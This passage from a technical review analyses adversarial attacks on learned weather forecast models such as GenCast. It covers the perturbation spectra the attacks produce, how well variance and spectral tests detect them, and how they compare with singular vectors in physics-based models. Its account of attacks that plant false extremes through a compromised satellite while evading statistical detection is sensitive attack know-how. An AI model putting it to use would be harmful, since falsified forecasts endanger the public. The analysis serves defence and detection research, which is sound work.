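Any field on the sphere is a weighted sum of these patterns. To find the weight δ_n^m of one pattern in a perturbation, multiply δ by the pattern and average over the globe, counting each grid point by the area it represents. If the patterns have a mean square of 1, the spectrum is

S_n = |δ_n^−n|² + … + |δ_n^n|²,

and the variance of δ is the sum of S_n over all n from 1 upward. (The n = 0 term is the global mean.) A limit on the standard deviation thus caps the sum of the spectrum and leaves its shape free.

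The shortest wave a grid can represent spans two grid intervals. This is about 222 km on a 1° grid, or wavenumber n = 180, and about 56 km on a 0.25° grid, or n = 720. Ordinary weather systems have wavenumbers far below both limits. For example, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) isolates the fine detail of a winter storm with a filter centred on n = 50, or 800 km.

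Uncorrelated grid noise is what one gets by drawing an independent random number at every grid point. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) describes its use for making ensembles, with a fresh draw for every location, variable and ensemble member. Such noise favours no pattern, so on average every harmonic receives about the same variance. But there are 2n + 1 harmonics at each n: 21 at n = 10 and 361 at n = 180. S_n therefore rises in proportion to 2n + 1, and most of the variance ends up at short wavelengths simply because most of the patterns are there. Up to n = 180 there are 181² harmonics in all, of which 90² have n below 90. Three quarters of the variance of the noise thus lies at wavelengths shorter than about 450 km, and only 1.3% at wavelengths of 2,000 km or more. (These shares are approximate for a latitude-longitude grid, whose points crowd together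 near the poles.)

Some papers plot the average over m instead of the sum. The formula in *Fast generation of spectrally-shaped disorder, on the sphere* (2026), for instance, divides by 2n + 1, so uncorrelated noise has a flat spectrum. In the summed form, the spectrum of the same noise rises 17-fold between n = 10 and n = 180. Anyone comparing two published spectra has to check whether each shows a sum or an average, and whether it shows power or its square root, since taking the root halves every slope on a logarithmic plot.

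### The spectra of weather and of forecast errors

Aircraft measurements show that the kinetic energy of the wind in the upper troposphere falls off with wavenumber n roughly as n⁻³ between wavelengths of about 3,000 km and 500 km. At shorter wavelengths it falls more slowly, roughly as n^(−5/3). Turbulence theory predicts a slope of −3 for two-dimensional flow and −5/3 for three-dimensional flow. Large-scale flow is nearly two-dimensional, so the −3 slope is not surprising. The −5/3 slope is harder to explain, because the atmosphere is much too shallow for ordinary three-dimensional turbulence at wavelengths of hundreds of kilometres, and meteorologists still disagree about the cause.

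The height of a pressure surface has an even steeper spectrum. Under geostrophic balance, the wind is proportional to the slope of the height field, and taking the slope multiplies the variance at wavenumber n by about n². Wind energy that falls as n⁻³ therefore corresponds to height variance that falls as n⁻⁵. Between n = 10 and n = 80, wind energy drops by a factor of about 500 and height variance by a factor of about 33,000.

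Small amounts of grid-scale noise are therefore much easier to detect in height than in wind. Lam and colleagues found small peaks in the spectrum of GraphCast's output at wavelengths near 100 km, especially in the 500 hPa height, and traced them to the model's internal mesh. The analyses produced by the neural network in *HealDA* (2026) have less short-wavelength variance than ERA5 in almost every variable, but more in the 500 hPa height. If an adversarial δ contains short-wavelength noise in the 500 hPa height, the noise is likely to be detectable in that field first.

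The error spectrum of a short forecast is much flatter than the weather's spectrum at long wavelengths and approaches the weather's steep decline at short ones. Twelve hours ahead, a good forecast places a 5,000 km wave almost perfectly, so the error at that scale is a tiny fraction of the natural variance. A 200 km ripple is much harder to place. Once the forecast ripple is unrelated to the real one, the error variance levels off at twice the natural variance.

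Assimilation systems often summarize the spatial correlation of errors with a distance L, over which errors at neighbouring points resemble each other. If the correlation falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2L²), the summed error spectrum at total wavenumber n is proportional to n exp(−n²L²/2a²), where a is Earth's radius. This spectrum peaks near n = a/L. For L = 200 km, the peak is at n = 32, a wavelength of 1,250 km. The spectrum of real errors has a longer tail toward high n than this formula gives, but real errors are still far from uncorrelated noise.

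Differences between ensemble members offer another view of forecast error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) computed the kinetic energy of such differences for four learned ensemble models. In all four, the peak of the spectrum moved toward longer wavelengths as the forecast went on, as it should when small scales lose their predictability first. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM had an odd start, however. At the first time step its spectrum was almost flat beyond n = 100, which the paper attributes to white noise that the model injects to make its members differ. (In a summed spectrum, true white noise would still rise between n = 100 and n = 180, but only by a factor of 1.8, which is hard to see on an axis covering many powers of ten.)

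The same paper adds a second diagnostic that would suit an adversarial δ, which splits the wind into a part that rotates and a part that converges or diverges. In balanced large-scale flow, nearly all the energy is in the rotating part, while in random wind noise it is split equally between the two. In NeuralGCM's ensemble differences, the energy spectra of the two parts merged at around n = 100, the same wavenumber at which the spectrum went flat. The diagnostic tests both scale and balance, and it needs only the two wind components.

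### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast on a 1° grid with 65,160 points and more than five million values per atmospheric state. They assumed an attacker who knows the model completely and has taken control of one polar-orbiting weather satellite. GenCast takes in two states 12 hours apart, and the attack alters both. After each round of optimization, it corrects the perturbation of every variable v with the formula

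δ ← (δ − μ_v) × min(ε, σ_v) / σ_v,

where μ_v and σ_v are the mean and standard deviation of δ over all grid points. This step sets the mean to zero and shrinks any perturbation whose standard deviation exceeds ε. In spectral terms it removes little more than the n = 0 component and caps the sum of the rest.

GenCast refines random noise in many steps, and computing the gradient through all of them is impractical. Earlier attacks on such models went straight from a single noise level to the result. Imgrund and colleagues instead pass through two noise levels in each forecast step, one high and one low, and draw them at random in each of 50 rounds. They also use momentum and a gradually shrinking step size. Without these refinements, the attack changed the forecast wind only 56% as much, the temperature 63% as much and the precipitation 18% as much.

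They drew 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres for the main experiment, and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the input from two days before that date, trying to produce a false extreme of wind, temperature or 12-hour precipitation in the city. To count as extreme, the change had to exceed a threshold derived from the 99th percentile of yearly maximum anomalies, averaged over the globe. For precipitation, Ueyama and colleagues used a similar method and got a threshold of about 67 mm in 12 hours.

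Imgrund and colleagues measured the strength of an attack as an increase in noise relative to the background error, and tested values from 0.02% to 0.25%. On average, an increase of about 0.08% was enough to produce false extremes of wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for precipitation. At 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 m/s to wind speed, 24.6 °C to temperature or 221 mm to precipitation. Two older attacks, adapted from work on image generators and robot control, never reached the thresholds for wind and precipitation within this limit, though one of them, DP-Attacker, reached the threshold for temperature.

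Cities farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the uneven grid is the cause, and a simple calculation supports this. A 1° grid has twice as many points per square kilometre at 60° latitude as at the equator. The standard deviation weights every point equally, so a perturbation of a given area and amplitude takes up twice as much of the allowed variance at 60° as at the equator.

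The attack can also hide real extremes. Starting two and a half days before each event's peak, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the Bay of Bengal coast and lowered the forecast temperatures around the North Sea during the 2006 European heat wave to 5 to 10 °C. It also moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. In the Amphan case, the intermediate forecasts show the storm dropping its rain over the ocean, which Imgrund and colleagues find plausible. For Katrina, they optimized only the wind, and the low-pressure centre moved with it. Both observations are about the forecast and are little evidence about δ, because a learned model can turn an implausible input into plausible weather.

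### How large a 0.25% increase in noise is

Independent errors add as variances. If the background error has standard deviation σ_b and the attacker adds a perturbation with standard deviation ε, the total is √(σ_b² + ε²). For this to exceed σ_b by 0.25%,

ε = σ_b √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.071 σ_b.

The perturbation has about 7% of the background error's standard deviation, 28 times the percentage quoted, and 0.5% of its variance. The same conversion for the other noise levels gives:

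| Increase in total noise | Standard deviation of δ, relative to background error | Variance of δ, relative to background error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.05% | 3.2% | 0.10% |
| 0.08% | 4.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.25% | 7.1% | 0.50% |

Because δ scales with the square root of the increase in noise, an increase a hundred times smaller would make δ only ten times smaller. These perturbations are still small, but larger than the quoted percentages suggest.

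The paper's wording could also mean that δ itself has only 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. This is unlikely, because the limit of 0.07 in the original implementation matches the 0.071 above. Ueyama and colleagues give that limit "in normalized units", which is ambiguous. In machine learning, such units usually mean the standard deviation of the weather itself, and the limits of 21 m for the 500 hPa height and 0.8 m/s for the wind assume this. If the unit is instead the background error, and that error is, say, 5 m for the height and 1.5 m/s for the wind, the limits are only 0.35 m and 0.1 m/s.

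The choice of unit also affects how easily δ can be balanced. The smaller pair of limits is in geostrophic balance at a wavelength of about 2,000 km, the scale of ordinary weather systems, instead of 15,000 km. A balanced δ can therefore use its full allowance under limits based on background error, although nothing in the optimization favors balance.

The abstract also describes the size as a change to less than 0.1% of the measurements. The constraint doesn't limit how many values change, so δ can be nonzero at every grid point and in every variable, although readers may take the abstract to mean that 99.9% of the values stay the same. Imgrund and colleagues don't object to global perturbations, because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each point about twice a day.

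They derive the 0.25% from the roughly 100 satellites whose data ECMWF uses. One satellite would then account for about 1% of the total observation error, and they chose a lower figure to be cautious. To measure the background error, they ran GenCast for a single 12-hour step, subtracted the corresponding ERA5 state and averaged the squared differences over all grid points. Each variable therefore has a single error value, which applies both to central Europe, where observations are dense and errors small, and to the Southern Ocean.

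A limit on the global standard deviation also permits large local changes. If δ is zero except on 0.5% of the grid points, a patch of about 18° by 18° at this resolution, the limit allows a standard deviation inside the patch of 0.071/√0.005, or 1.0 times the background error. Over a well-observed region, where the true background error is well below the global average, such a δ would be larger than the errors that are supposed to make it hard to detect.

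### The variance test

To find out whether a weather service could notice the attack, Imgrund and colleagues model the analysis as

analysis = truth + N(0, σ_b²) + N(0, ε²) = truth + N(0, σ_b² + ε²),

where N(0, σ²) stands for Gaussian noise with variance σ². The attack raises the variance of the error from σ_b² to σ_b² + ε². A chi-square test for the variance takes N error values with sample variance s² and compares (N − 1)s²/σ_b² with the chi-square distribution, which it would follow if there were no attack. A value too far in the upper tail counts as a detection. They assume that the defender knows σ_b exactly and that it is the same everywhere, which favours the defender. For each target they used the smallest increase in noise that produces a false extreme, extrapolating beyond 0.25% where necessary.

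| Attack | Wind cases detected | Temperature cases detected | Precipitation cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The comparison with the older attacks is convincing because those attacks need much more noise. The low rates in the bottom row are harder to interpret, because they depend on the number of values in the test and its allowed false-alarm rate, and the paper states neither. A variance estimated from N independent values has a relative standard error of √(2/N), which is 0.55% for one variable at 65,160 points and 0.06% for five million values. An attack at the 0.08% noise level raises the variance by 0.16%. With the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would catch about 9% of such attacks in the first case and about 80% in the second. A test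 for increased variance flags altered data more often than clean data, so a detection rate of 0.2% implies a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, which is a very strict setting.

The test would do worse with real errors than with the independent errors that Imgrund and colleagues assume, because neighbouring errors are correlated and five million values include far fewer independent ones. For the Gaussian correlation above, with L = 200 km, a global field is equivalent to about 4a²/L² ≈ 4,000 independent values. The standard error of its variance is then 2.2%, more than four times the 0.5% that the strongest attack adds. Imgrund and colleagues are right that total variance is a poor way to detect their attack.

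But the correlation that weakens this test makes a better one possible. Correlated errors have little variance at short wavelengths, so a small δ can stand out there. Suppose that the natural error variance falls as n⁻³ from n = 10 to n = 180. Treating n as continuous, the share of it between n = 150 and n = 180 (wavelengths of about 270 to 220 km) is

(150⁻² − 180⁻²) / (10⁻² − 180⁻²) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%.

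If all of δ lies in this band, its variance, which is 0.5% of the total error variance, is about 3.7 times that of the natural error there. The band then contains 4.7 times as much variance as it would from natural error alone. In a set of slides, Imgrund and colleagues summarize their threat model with the inequality σ² ≫ ε², meaning that natural noise is much greater than the attacker's. This inequality holds for the total variances but not within this band.

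The excess would be easy to detect. The band contains 181² − 150² = 10,261 harmonics, enough to estimate its variance to within 1.4% from a single field. The defender would not need to know the natural spectrum well, because even if the true natural error in the band were twice the expected amount, δ would still nearly triple it.

The outcome depends on how steeply the natural spectrum falls:

| Natural error | Share of its variance at n = 150–180 | δ in this band, relative to the natural error there |
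|---|---|---|
| Falls as n⁻³ from n = 10 | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| Falls as n^(−5/3) from n = 10 | 2.2% | 0.23 |
| Independent at every point | 31% | 0.016 |

In the second case δ adds 23% to the band, which a defender could detect only with a fairly accurate estimate of the natural spectrum. In the third case, which the chi-square test assumes, δ adds 1.6%, barely more than the sampling error. Assuming independent errors therefore makes short-wavelength noise look far more natural than it is.

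The example shows what a test of total variance can miss, but it is not evidence that the published δ lies at short wavelengths. If δ lay between n = 10 and n = 20, where an n⁻³ spectrum has 75% of its variance, it would add only 0.7% to that band's variance. The band has just 341 harmonics, so its variance is uncertain by 7.7%, and a spectral test would miss δ too. Such a δ would resemble natural error in both size and scale, so detecting it would mean looking for other irregularities, such as a lack of balance or a mismatch between the perturbations to the two input states. Real errors 12 hours apart are related because the short forecast carries them from one analysis to the next, whereas the constraint applies to the two perturbations separately.

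A field's total variance can hide errors at particular wavelengths, even in a forecast that has not been attacked. Pasquini and colleagues found that the wind forecast by Bris had too little variance at long wavelengths and too much at short ones, and these errors partly cancel in the total.

An attacker may be unable to introduce short-wavelength noise into an analysis. Imgrund and colleagues alter the finished analysis on the grid, but acknowledge that a real attacker controls only the observations. In a conventional assimilation system, one false observation changes the analysis over the whole surrounding area, in a pattern set by the assumed correlations of the background error. False observations therefore produce changes that are smooth at roughly the scale of natural errors, and the system strongly damps anything at n = 150–180. If the published δ consists mostly of such short waves,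 it would be easier to detect than the variance test suggests and harder to produce by tampering with a satellite. Learned assimilation systems, which take in observations directly, may not provide the same protection.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude in their April 2025 preprint that statistical detection is not a viable defence. They repeat the conclusion in the version published that October, but partly concede the limits of their test in a new paragraph on better detection. They write that other error models might do better than Gaussian noise and that physical inconsistencies could reveal the attack, but warn that natural data also contain inconsistencies and that an anomaly detector might reject genuine extremes. Their results show that the perturbations are too small for a test of total variance to detect, which is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract.

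### The search for a published spectrum

Neither version of the paper includes a spectrum of δ, and no other study appears to have published one for an unconstrained attack on a weather model. Existing work describes δ in other ways or gives the spectrum of a different quantity.

Ueyama and colleagues reran the attack and measured the size of δ at each level. They found the largest values high in the atmosphere but did not break δ down by wavelength. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* maps the changes its attack makes to GraphCast's two input states for Hurricane Irene (2011). Maps show whether a perturbation is mostly broad or mostly speckled, but they are little help in finding a faint short-wave component under a stronger broad one, which is the case that matters for detection.

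For GenCast, Price and colleagues plot spectra of ten variables, but these are spectra of whole forecast fields, not of perturbations. Froelich and Engelke also describe the forecast, reporting that their attacks on the 0.25° version of GraphCast steer tropical cyclones effectively but leave the storms blurrier and without realistic gradients of temperature, height and wind. This blurring does not show that the perturbations are smooth, because a network can respond to fine noise with a broad change.

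Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, come closer. They used NeuralGCM's gradient to find an initial state that would intensify the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, and published a Fourier spectrum of the difference in 500 hPa height between the altered and original forecasts, taken along latitude 57.2° over the last three days of the event. The difference is greatest at wavenumbers 2 to 5 and peaks at 3, which means three waves around the circle of latitude, each about 7,200 km long. A heat wave needs a large, persistent high, so an optimizer that succeeds in making one will produce long waves at the end, whatever δ looked like at the start. In this case δ cannot have been fine noise, because the model's 2.8° grid represents nothing shorter than about 620 km and the optimizer adjusted the spherical harmonic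 coefficients directly.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced the largest collection of optimized perturbations by adjusting GraphCast's input to make its forecasts more accurate for 732 start times in 2020. An attack uses the same method but targets a false forecast instead of the weather that occurred. The adjustments are about as large as typical analysis errors, and their average has broad, physically sensible patterns, such as stronger rising motion near the equator and drier air over the subtropical oceans.

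However, the smooth average could hide considerable noise in the individual adjustments. If each contained random noise unrelated to the others, the average of 732 would retain only 1/√732 of the noise's amplitude, or about 4%. There are signs of noise in the individual fields. Vonich and Hakim mention that their method can introduce rapidly decaying noise, and the standard deviation of the 850 hPa temperature adjustments shows a faint web along the edges of GraphCast's internal mesh, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere. Optimized perturbations can evidently combine broad physical structure with small-scale traces of the network. A spectrum of the individual fields would show how much variance belongs to each.

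To set the noise limit for their attack on GenCast, Imgrund and colleagues computed differences between 12-hour GenCast forecasts and ERA5. Dividing the spectrum of δ by the spectrum of these differences at each wavenumber n would show at which scales δ exceeds natural error. A ratio near 0.005 at every n would mean that δ has the same spectral shape as natural error, while a ratio above 1 at high n would rule that out. The differences come from a learned forecast, whose errors near the grid scale may be peculiar to the network, so the ERA5 ensemble would be a useful second reference at longer wavelengths.

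## The fastest-growing perturbations in physics-based models

If the missing spectrum showed that an adversarial δ is mostly small-scale, unlike any weather system, that alone would be weak evidence that the attack exploits a fault in the network. Meteorologists have computed optimized perturbations for physics-based models since the early 1990s, and those also look odd. They are finely structured and lean steeply with height. An attack on a perfect model of the atmosphere would probably find something similar.

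### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

If two runs of a physics-based model start from states that differ by δ, the difference between their forecasts evolves almost linearly while it stays small. At the end of the forecast, the difference is approximately Mδ, where M is a matrix that depends on the day's weather and the forecast length. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008) say that this approximation holds for about one to two days for differences the size of typical analysis errors, at scales of hundreds of kilometres.

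M is far too large to store. For a state of ten million values it would have 10¹⁴ entries. Modellers instead differentiate the forecast code step by step, which gives them two new programs. The tangent-linear model takes in δ and returns Mδ. The adjoint model goes through the same steps in reverse order and multiplies by the transposed matrix Mᵀ. If J is some quantity in the forecast and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the final state, the adjoint returns

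g = Mᵀ∇J,

the gradient of J with respect to the initial state. A single backward run thus gives the sensitivity of the forecast to every input value. Errico, in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, lists data assimilation, parameter estimation and stability analysis among the uses of such fields.

An attack performs the same calculation when it works backward through a network. Neural network software does this automatically, whereas an adjoint of a physics-based model takes great effort to write and maintain. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) avoids the need for an adjoint by using a method based only on forward runs.

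### Growth without unstable modes

A singular vector is the perturbation that grows most over a fixed time, which depends on how one measures size. Write the squared size as δᵀWδ at the start and (Mδ)ᵀE(Mδ) at the end, where W and E are matrices of weights. The growth factor σ is then given by

σ² = (δᵀMᵀEMδ) / (δᵀWδ).

Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives

MᵀEMδ = σ²Wδ,

so the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of MᵀEM relative to W. The leading one has the largest σ. The second grows most among the perturbations that are orthogonal to the first (as measured by W), and so on. To find the leading ones, ECMWF runs the tangent-linear model forward and the adjoint back, over and over.

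A perturbation can grow in this sense even when the system has no unstable mode. Take an invented system of two variables that change each day according to

x → 0.8x + 3y,  y → 0.6y.

This system has two modes, or patterns that keep their shape. They shrink by 20% and 40% a day, so every perturbation eventually dies out. Yet a perturbation that starts as (x, y) = (0, 1) becomes (3, 0.6) after one day. Its x value peaks at 4.4 on the third day and falls to 0.2 by the twentieth. If W and E add up the squares of x and y, the leading singular vector is (0.25, 0.97), with σ = 3.2.

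The perturbation grows because it starts as two large patterns that nearly cancel but decay at different rates. The two modes, (1, 0) and (−15, 1), point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the starting perturbation (0, 1) is the sum of the second mode and 15 times the first. After a day, the cancellation is less complete. The perturbation has also changed from almost pure y to mostly x, so its initial form can't be guessed by looking at the disturbance it turns into.

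### Singular vectors of the atmosphere

In the atmosphere, the growth is faster. Buizza and Palmer (1995), in *The Singular-Vector Structure of the Atmospheric Global Circulation*, analysed routine calculations from December 1992 to August 1993 and three case studies. Some singular vectors grew tenfold in 36 hours. In winter, typically at least 35 independent singular vectors grew at least fourfold. They clustered in the two storm tracks of the northern hemisphere and along the subtropical jet over North Africa.

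The most common kind of singular vector starts as a compact disturbance in the lower troposphere at middle latitudes. As it grows, it spreads upward into the jet stream, where it is strongest at the end of the period, and its dominant horizontal wavenumber falls. Buizza and Palmer also found some that start in the tropical upper troposphere, and others at high latitudes with nearly the same pattern at every level.

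A midlatitude singular vector typically starts out leaning westward with height. This lean is against the shear, because the westerly wind strengthens with height, so the shear gradually tilts the pattern upright. If the wind at 500 hPa is 10 m/s faster than at 850 hPa, a pattern whose top lies 860 km west of its base is upright after a day. While the pattern leans westward, it can draw energy from the north-south temperature contrast, as an ordinary developing storm does.

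Perturbations grow partly because their scale increases. In two-dimensional flow with uniform background vorticity, a wave keeps its vorticity ζ as shear stretches it, and its wind is ζ/K, where K is its wavenumber. Stretching the wave to 2.5 times its length therefore makes its wind 2.5 times as strong and its energy about six times as great. A similar effect occurs in the vertical, where the effects of thin sloping layers of alternating sign on the wind largely cancel until the layers become upright. A perturbation that starts at a smaller scale can grow more in this way.

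Hartmann, Buizza and Palmer (1995), in *Singular Vectors*, tested how much the small scales matter. They computed three-day singular vectors with two versions of the ECMWF model, T21 and T42, where the number is the highest total wavenumber the model represents. When they confined the initial perturbation to the upper half of the wavenumbers (the smaller scales), growth and final structure hardly changed, and the perturbation still developed into a full-sized weather system extending through most of the troposphere. When they allowed only the lower half, growth fell considerably and the structures were very different, varying less with height. Going from T21 to T42 roughly doubled the growth rates.

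"Small-scale" is relative here, since the upper half of the T42 spectrum covers wavelengths from about 1,800 down to 950 km. As of 2008, ECMWF still used T42 for the singular vectors that perturb its ensemble forecasts. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence about ripples of 250 km in GenCast or 60 km in GraphCast. The doubling between T21 and T42 suggests that the cut-off itself limited how fine the fastest-growing structures could be, so a finer model might well have found shorter ones. ECMWF's version for the extratropics also left out condensation, which makes it a poor baseline for attacks on rainfall. Unlike noise, the known singular vectors are organized at any scale, with the pattern at one level fitting the pattern at the next.

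### How the measure of size changes the answer

In the two-variable example, suppose that observations determine y ten times as precisely as x. An error of 0.1 in y is then as unusual as an error of 1 in x, so a sensible measure of initial size is x² + 100y². The equations for x and y remain the same, but the optimal perturbation shifts from y to x. The leading singular vector is now (0.94, 0.04), with σ = 0.85. Because σ is below 1, no perturbation grows any more by this measure.

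The same happens to a perturbation that an attacker computes from a gradient. Among all δ with δᵀWδ ≤ ε², the one that lowers J most, to first order, is

δ = −ε W⁻¹g / √(gᵀW⁻¹g).

The model determines g, but whoever sets the limit chooses W, so two attacks on the same model with the same target can produce perturbations with quite different spectra.

Three common measures of a perturbation's size differ only in how heavily they weight short waves. They are the mean square of the streamfunction (a field whose contours follow the rotating part of the wind), the kinetic energy, and the enstrophy, which is half the mean squared vorticity. For waves of equal streamfunction amplitude, the energy is proportional to n(n+1), where n is the total wavenumber, and the enstrophy is proportional to [n(n+1)]². A wave at n = 60 therefore has the same mean-square streamfunction as one at n = 10, but about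 33 times the energy and 1,100 times the enstrophy.

The initial structures get larger as the measure changes from streamfunction to kinetic energy to enstrophy. In *Singular vectors, finite-time normal modes, and error growth during blocking*, Frederiksen (2000) found small-scale disturbances with the streamfunction measure and intermediate-scale ones with kinetic energy. In *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors Using the Adjoint Technique*, Klinker, Rabier and Gelaro (1998) tried a measure similar to enstrophy instead of energy and got a sensitivity pattern whose scale they call unrealistically large.

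ECMWF uses total energy, which adds up

u² + v² + (c_p/T_r)T²

over the mass of the atmosphere, plus a term for surface pressure. Here u, v and T are the perturbations to the wind and temperature, c_p is the specific heat of air and T_r is a reference temperature. With T_r at 300 K, a change of 1 K counts as much as a wind of 1.8 m/s. The formula penalizes all horizontal scales of wind and temperature equally and contains no balance relation between them.

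The alternative is to measure a perturbation's size by the statistics of real errors. If B is the background-error covariance matrix, this means setting W = B⁻¹, so that perturbations of equal size are equally probable as errors (assuming Gaussian statistics). The optimal δ is then proportional to Bg. Multiplying the gradient g by B smooths it to the scale of typical errors and imposes whatever balance the assimilation system assumes.

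Palmer, Gelaro and colleagues (1998) argue in *Singular Vectors, Metrics, and Adaptive Observations* that, in principle, the question being studied determines the measure. A study of the effect of analysis errors has to use a measure based on analysis-error statistics, while a purely dynamical question requires a different one. They defend energy as a first approximation to those statistics, because observations constrain large scales more tightly than small ones and so leave relatively more error at small scales.

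Later evidence on this is mixed. *Cyclogenetic perturbations and analysis errors decomposed into singular vectors* (2005) reports that differences between operational analyses resemble the energy-based perturbations in vertical structure, but that short-range forecast errors agree better with an alternative measure. It also finds that the disturbances before real storms are often deep, with little vertical structure. Energy-based singular vectors therefore poorly represent how storms usually begin, even though a physics-based model produces them.

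### Key analysis errors

In the 1990s, meteorologists used the adjoint to correct forecasts after the fact. *Sensitivity of forecast errors to initial conditions* (Rabier, Klinker and colleagues, 1996) computed the gradient of the two-day forecast error with respect to the analysis, for forecasts in April 1994. The gradients were small-scale, tilted patterns in the middle and lower troposphere. Subtracting a suitably scaled gradient from the analysis reduced the two-day error by about a tenth on average, and the benefit grew later in the forecast.

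In effect, this is an attack that pushes the forecast toward the real weather. Klinker and colleagues repeated the step a few times and called the result "key analysis errors". In their case study, three steps brought the analysis closer to the observations and greatly improved the forecast. They saw no benefit from more steps.

Too many gradient steps fill the perturbation with noise. Suppose that each singular vector v_i grows by a factor σ_i into a pattern u_i, and that the forecast needs to change by c_i in each u_i. The first step gives v_i a weight proportional to σ_i c_i, but producing the full change exactly requires a weight of c_i/σ_i. For equal c_i, the first step therefore gives a direction that grows tenfold 100 times the weight of one that shrinks to a tenth. The exact solution reverses this ratio, even with a perfect model, so the perturbation consists mainly of structures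 that almost vanish during the forecast.

The improved forecasts suggested that these perturbations were the actual errors in the analysis. Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) tested this for December 2001 and January 2002 in *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations*. They computed key analysis errors with three measures of initial size: energy, background-error statistics, and an estimate of analysis-error statistics that also accounts for the observations. On 1 January, for example, the energy-based calculation attributed a temperature error of up to 12 K east of Japan to an error of 1.2 K over Japan two days earlier.

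The two measures based on error statistics gave similar patterns, which differed greatly from the energy-based one:

| Property | Energy | Error statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal structure | Fine, with trains of short waves | Smooth; temperature peaks at n = 5–10, vorticity at n = 15–25 |
| Tilt with height | Strong | Weaker |
| Usual location | In the most unstable regions | Just north or south of them |
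| Relative amplitude | More temperature, less vorticity | Less temperature, more vorticity |
| Forecasts for days 2–7 | Improved | Improved by a similar amount |
| Fit to observations, first 12 hours or so | Worse than before | Worse than before |

Over eastern Japan, the perturbations had opposite signs, so at most one of them could have been the true error there. Yet they improved the forecasts about equally.

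The fit to observations worsened only slightly, but the sample was large enough to show it clearly. For American wind profilers, the increase in misfit was significant at the 99% level in each of the first 12 hours. With about 80,000 observations in each hourly slot, an increase of only 0.01 m/s was enough to reach that level. In the journal version, Isaksen, Fisher and colleagues (2005) add that the early misfit grew with the number of steps. The 2004 paper argues against the possibility that a better analysis lies farther from the observations, because ECMWF's forecasts should then improve when its assimilation gives observations less weight, and tests had shown that they did not.

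Isaksen and colleagues conclude that the detailed structure of such perturbations cannot be interpreted as analysis error. This seems right, but the smooth patterns in the right-hand column depend on an approximate estimate of analysis-error statistics. They mention a case study of the storm Lothar (December 1999) in which singular vectors based on the exact version tilted much like the energy-based ones. A better description of real errors might therefore restore some of the odd-looking structure.

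The same ambiguity exists in learned models, where improving a forecast by changing the initial state does not prove that the initial state was wrong. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) cut the loss of GraphCast's ten-day forecasts for 36 start dates by 79% when they adjusted only the initial state, and by 76% when they adjusted only the network's weights.

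### Size limits in published attacks

Attackers usually choose W without discussing the choice. A limit on the standard deviation of each variable treats all horizontal scales alike, as the energy measure does for wind and temperature. Even a perfect physics-based model would therefore probably yield a fine-scale, tilted δ under such a limit. For geopotential, the limit resembles the streamfunction measure, which favoured the smallest scales of all. In the real atmosphere, however, height ripples without matching winds would soon radiate away as gravity waves.

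Separate limits also disturb the proportions between variables. The energy measure is a single budget, and a variable that hardly affects the forecast gets little of it. If each variable v has its own limit ε, the optimal perturbation (to first order, leaving aside the requirement of zero mean) is

δ_v = −ε g_v / (root-mean-square of g_v).

The perturbation δ then uses the full allowance for each variable, however little that variable contributes. Since these allowances need not be consistent with geostrophic balance, δ can be unbalanced even if the model's physics is perfect. An attack that stops early may leave some allowances unused, but that doesn't make its δ balanced.

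The vertical distribution of the perturbations also depends on the limit. Total energy weights each layer by its mass. Six of GenCast's 13 pressure levels are at 300 hPa or higher up, in the top 30% of the atmosphere's mass. Changes there use up relatively little of a limit that counts all levels equally. This could partly explain why Ueyama and colleagues found the largest perturbations high in the atmosphere, whereas midlatitude singular vectors mostly start lower down.

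A fair comparison would use the attack's target, lead time and size limit in a physics-based model with an adjoint. The main GenCast experiments use a two-day lead time, which is also the period over which ECMWF optimizes its singular vectors. If the physics-based model produced a similarly fine-scale and unbalanced δ, those features would be weak evidence about the network, and differences in location, tilt or organization across levels would be more informative.

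A stricter test is to compare the growth of δ in the learned model with the leading singular value of the linearized physics-based model, measuring size the same way in both. That value is the most any perturbation can grow in the linearized model. If it is 10 and δ grows 50-fold in the learned model, the excess growth has no counterpart in the linearized physics, whatever δ looks like. The comparison requires similar resolution and a physics-based model that includes condensation, because both affect the leading singular value. It also requires the size of the forecast change over the whole globe, whereas published studies mostly report the change at the attack's target.

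## Whether the gradients of learned models match physical sensitivities

Once an attacker has chosen a target and a size limit, the best small perturbation δ depends only on the model's gradient. If a learned model had the same gradient as an accurate physics-based model, the attacker would find the same δ in both, and the forecast would shift for physical reasons even if δ looked odd. Where the gradients differ, part of δ shifts the forecast only in the learned model.

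To test whether a learned model's gradients match physical sensitivities, researchers pick one forecast quantity, such as the wind energy over a bay 36 hours ahead. They compute its gradient with respect to the initial state twice, once by backpropagating through the learned model and once with the adjoint of a physics-based model. They compare the location, vertical structure, sign and scale of the two gradients.

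Many of these comparisons are by eye, but one number can summarize them. If ĝ is the learned gradient and g the physical one, their cosine similarity is

c = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| |g|),

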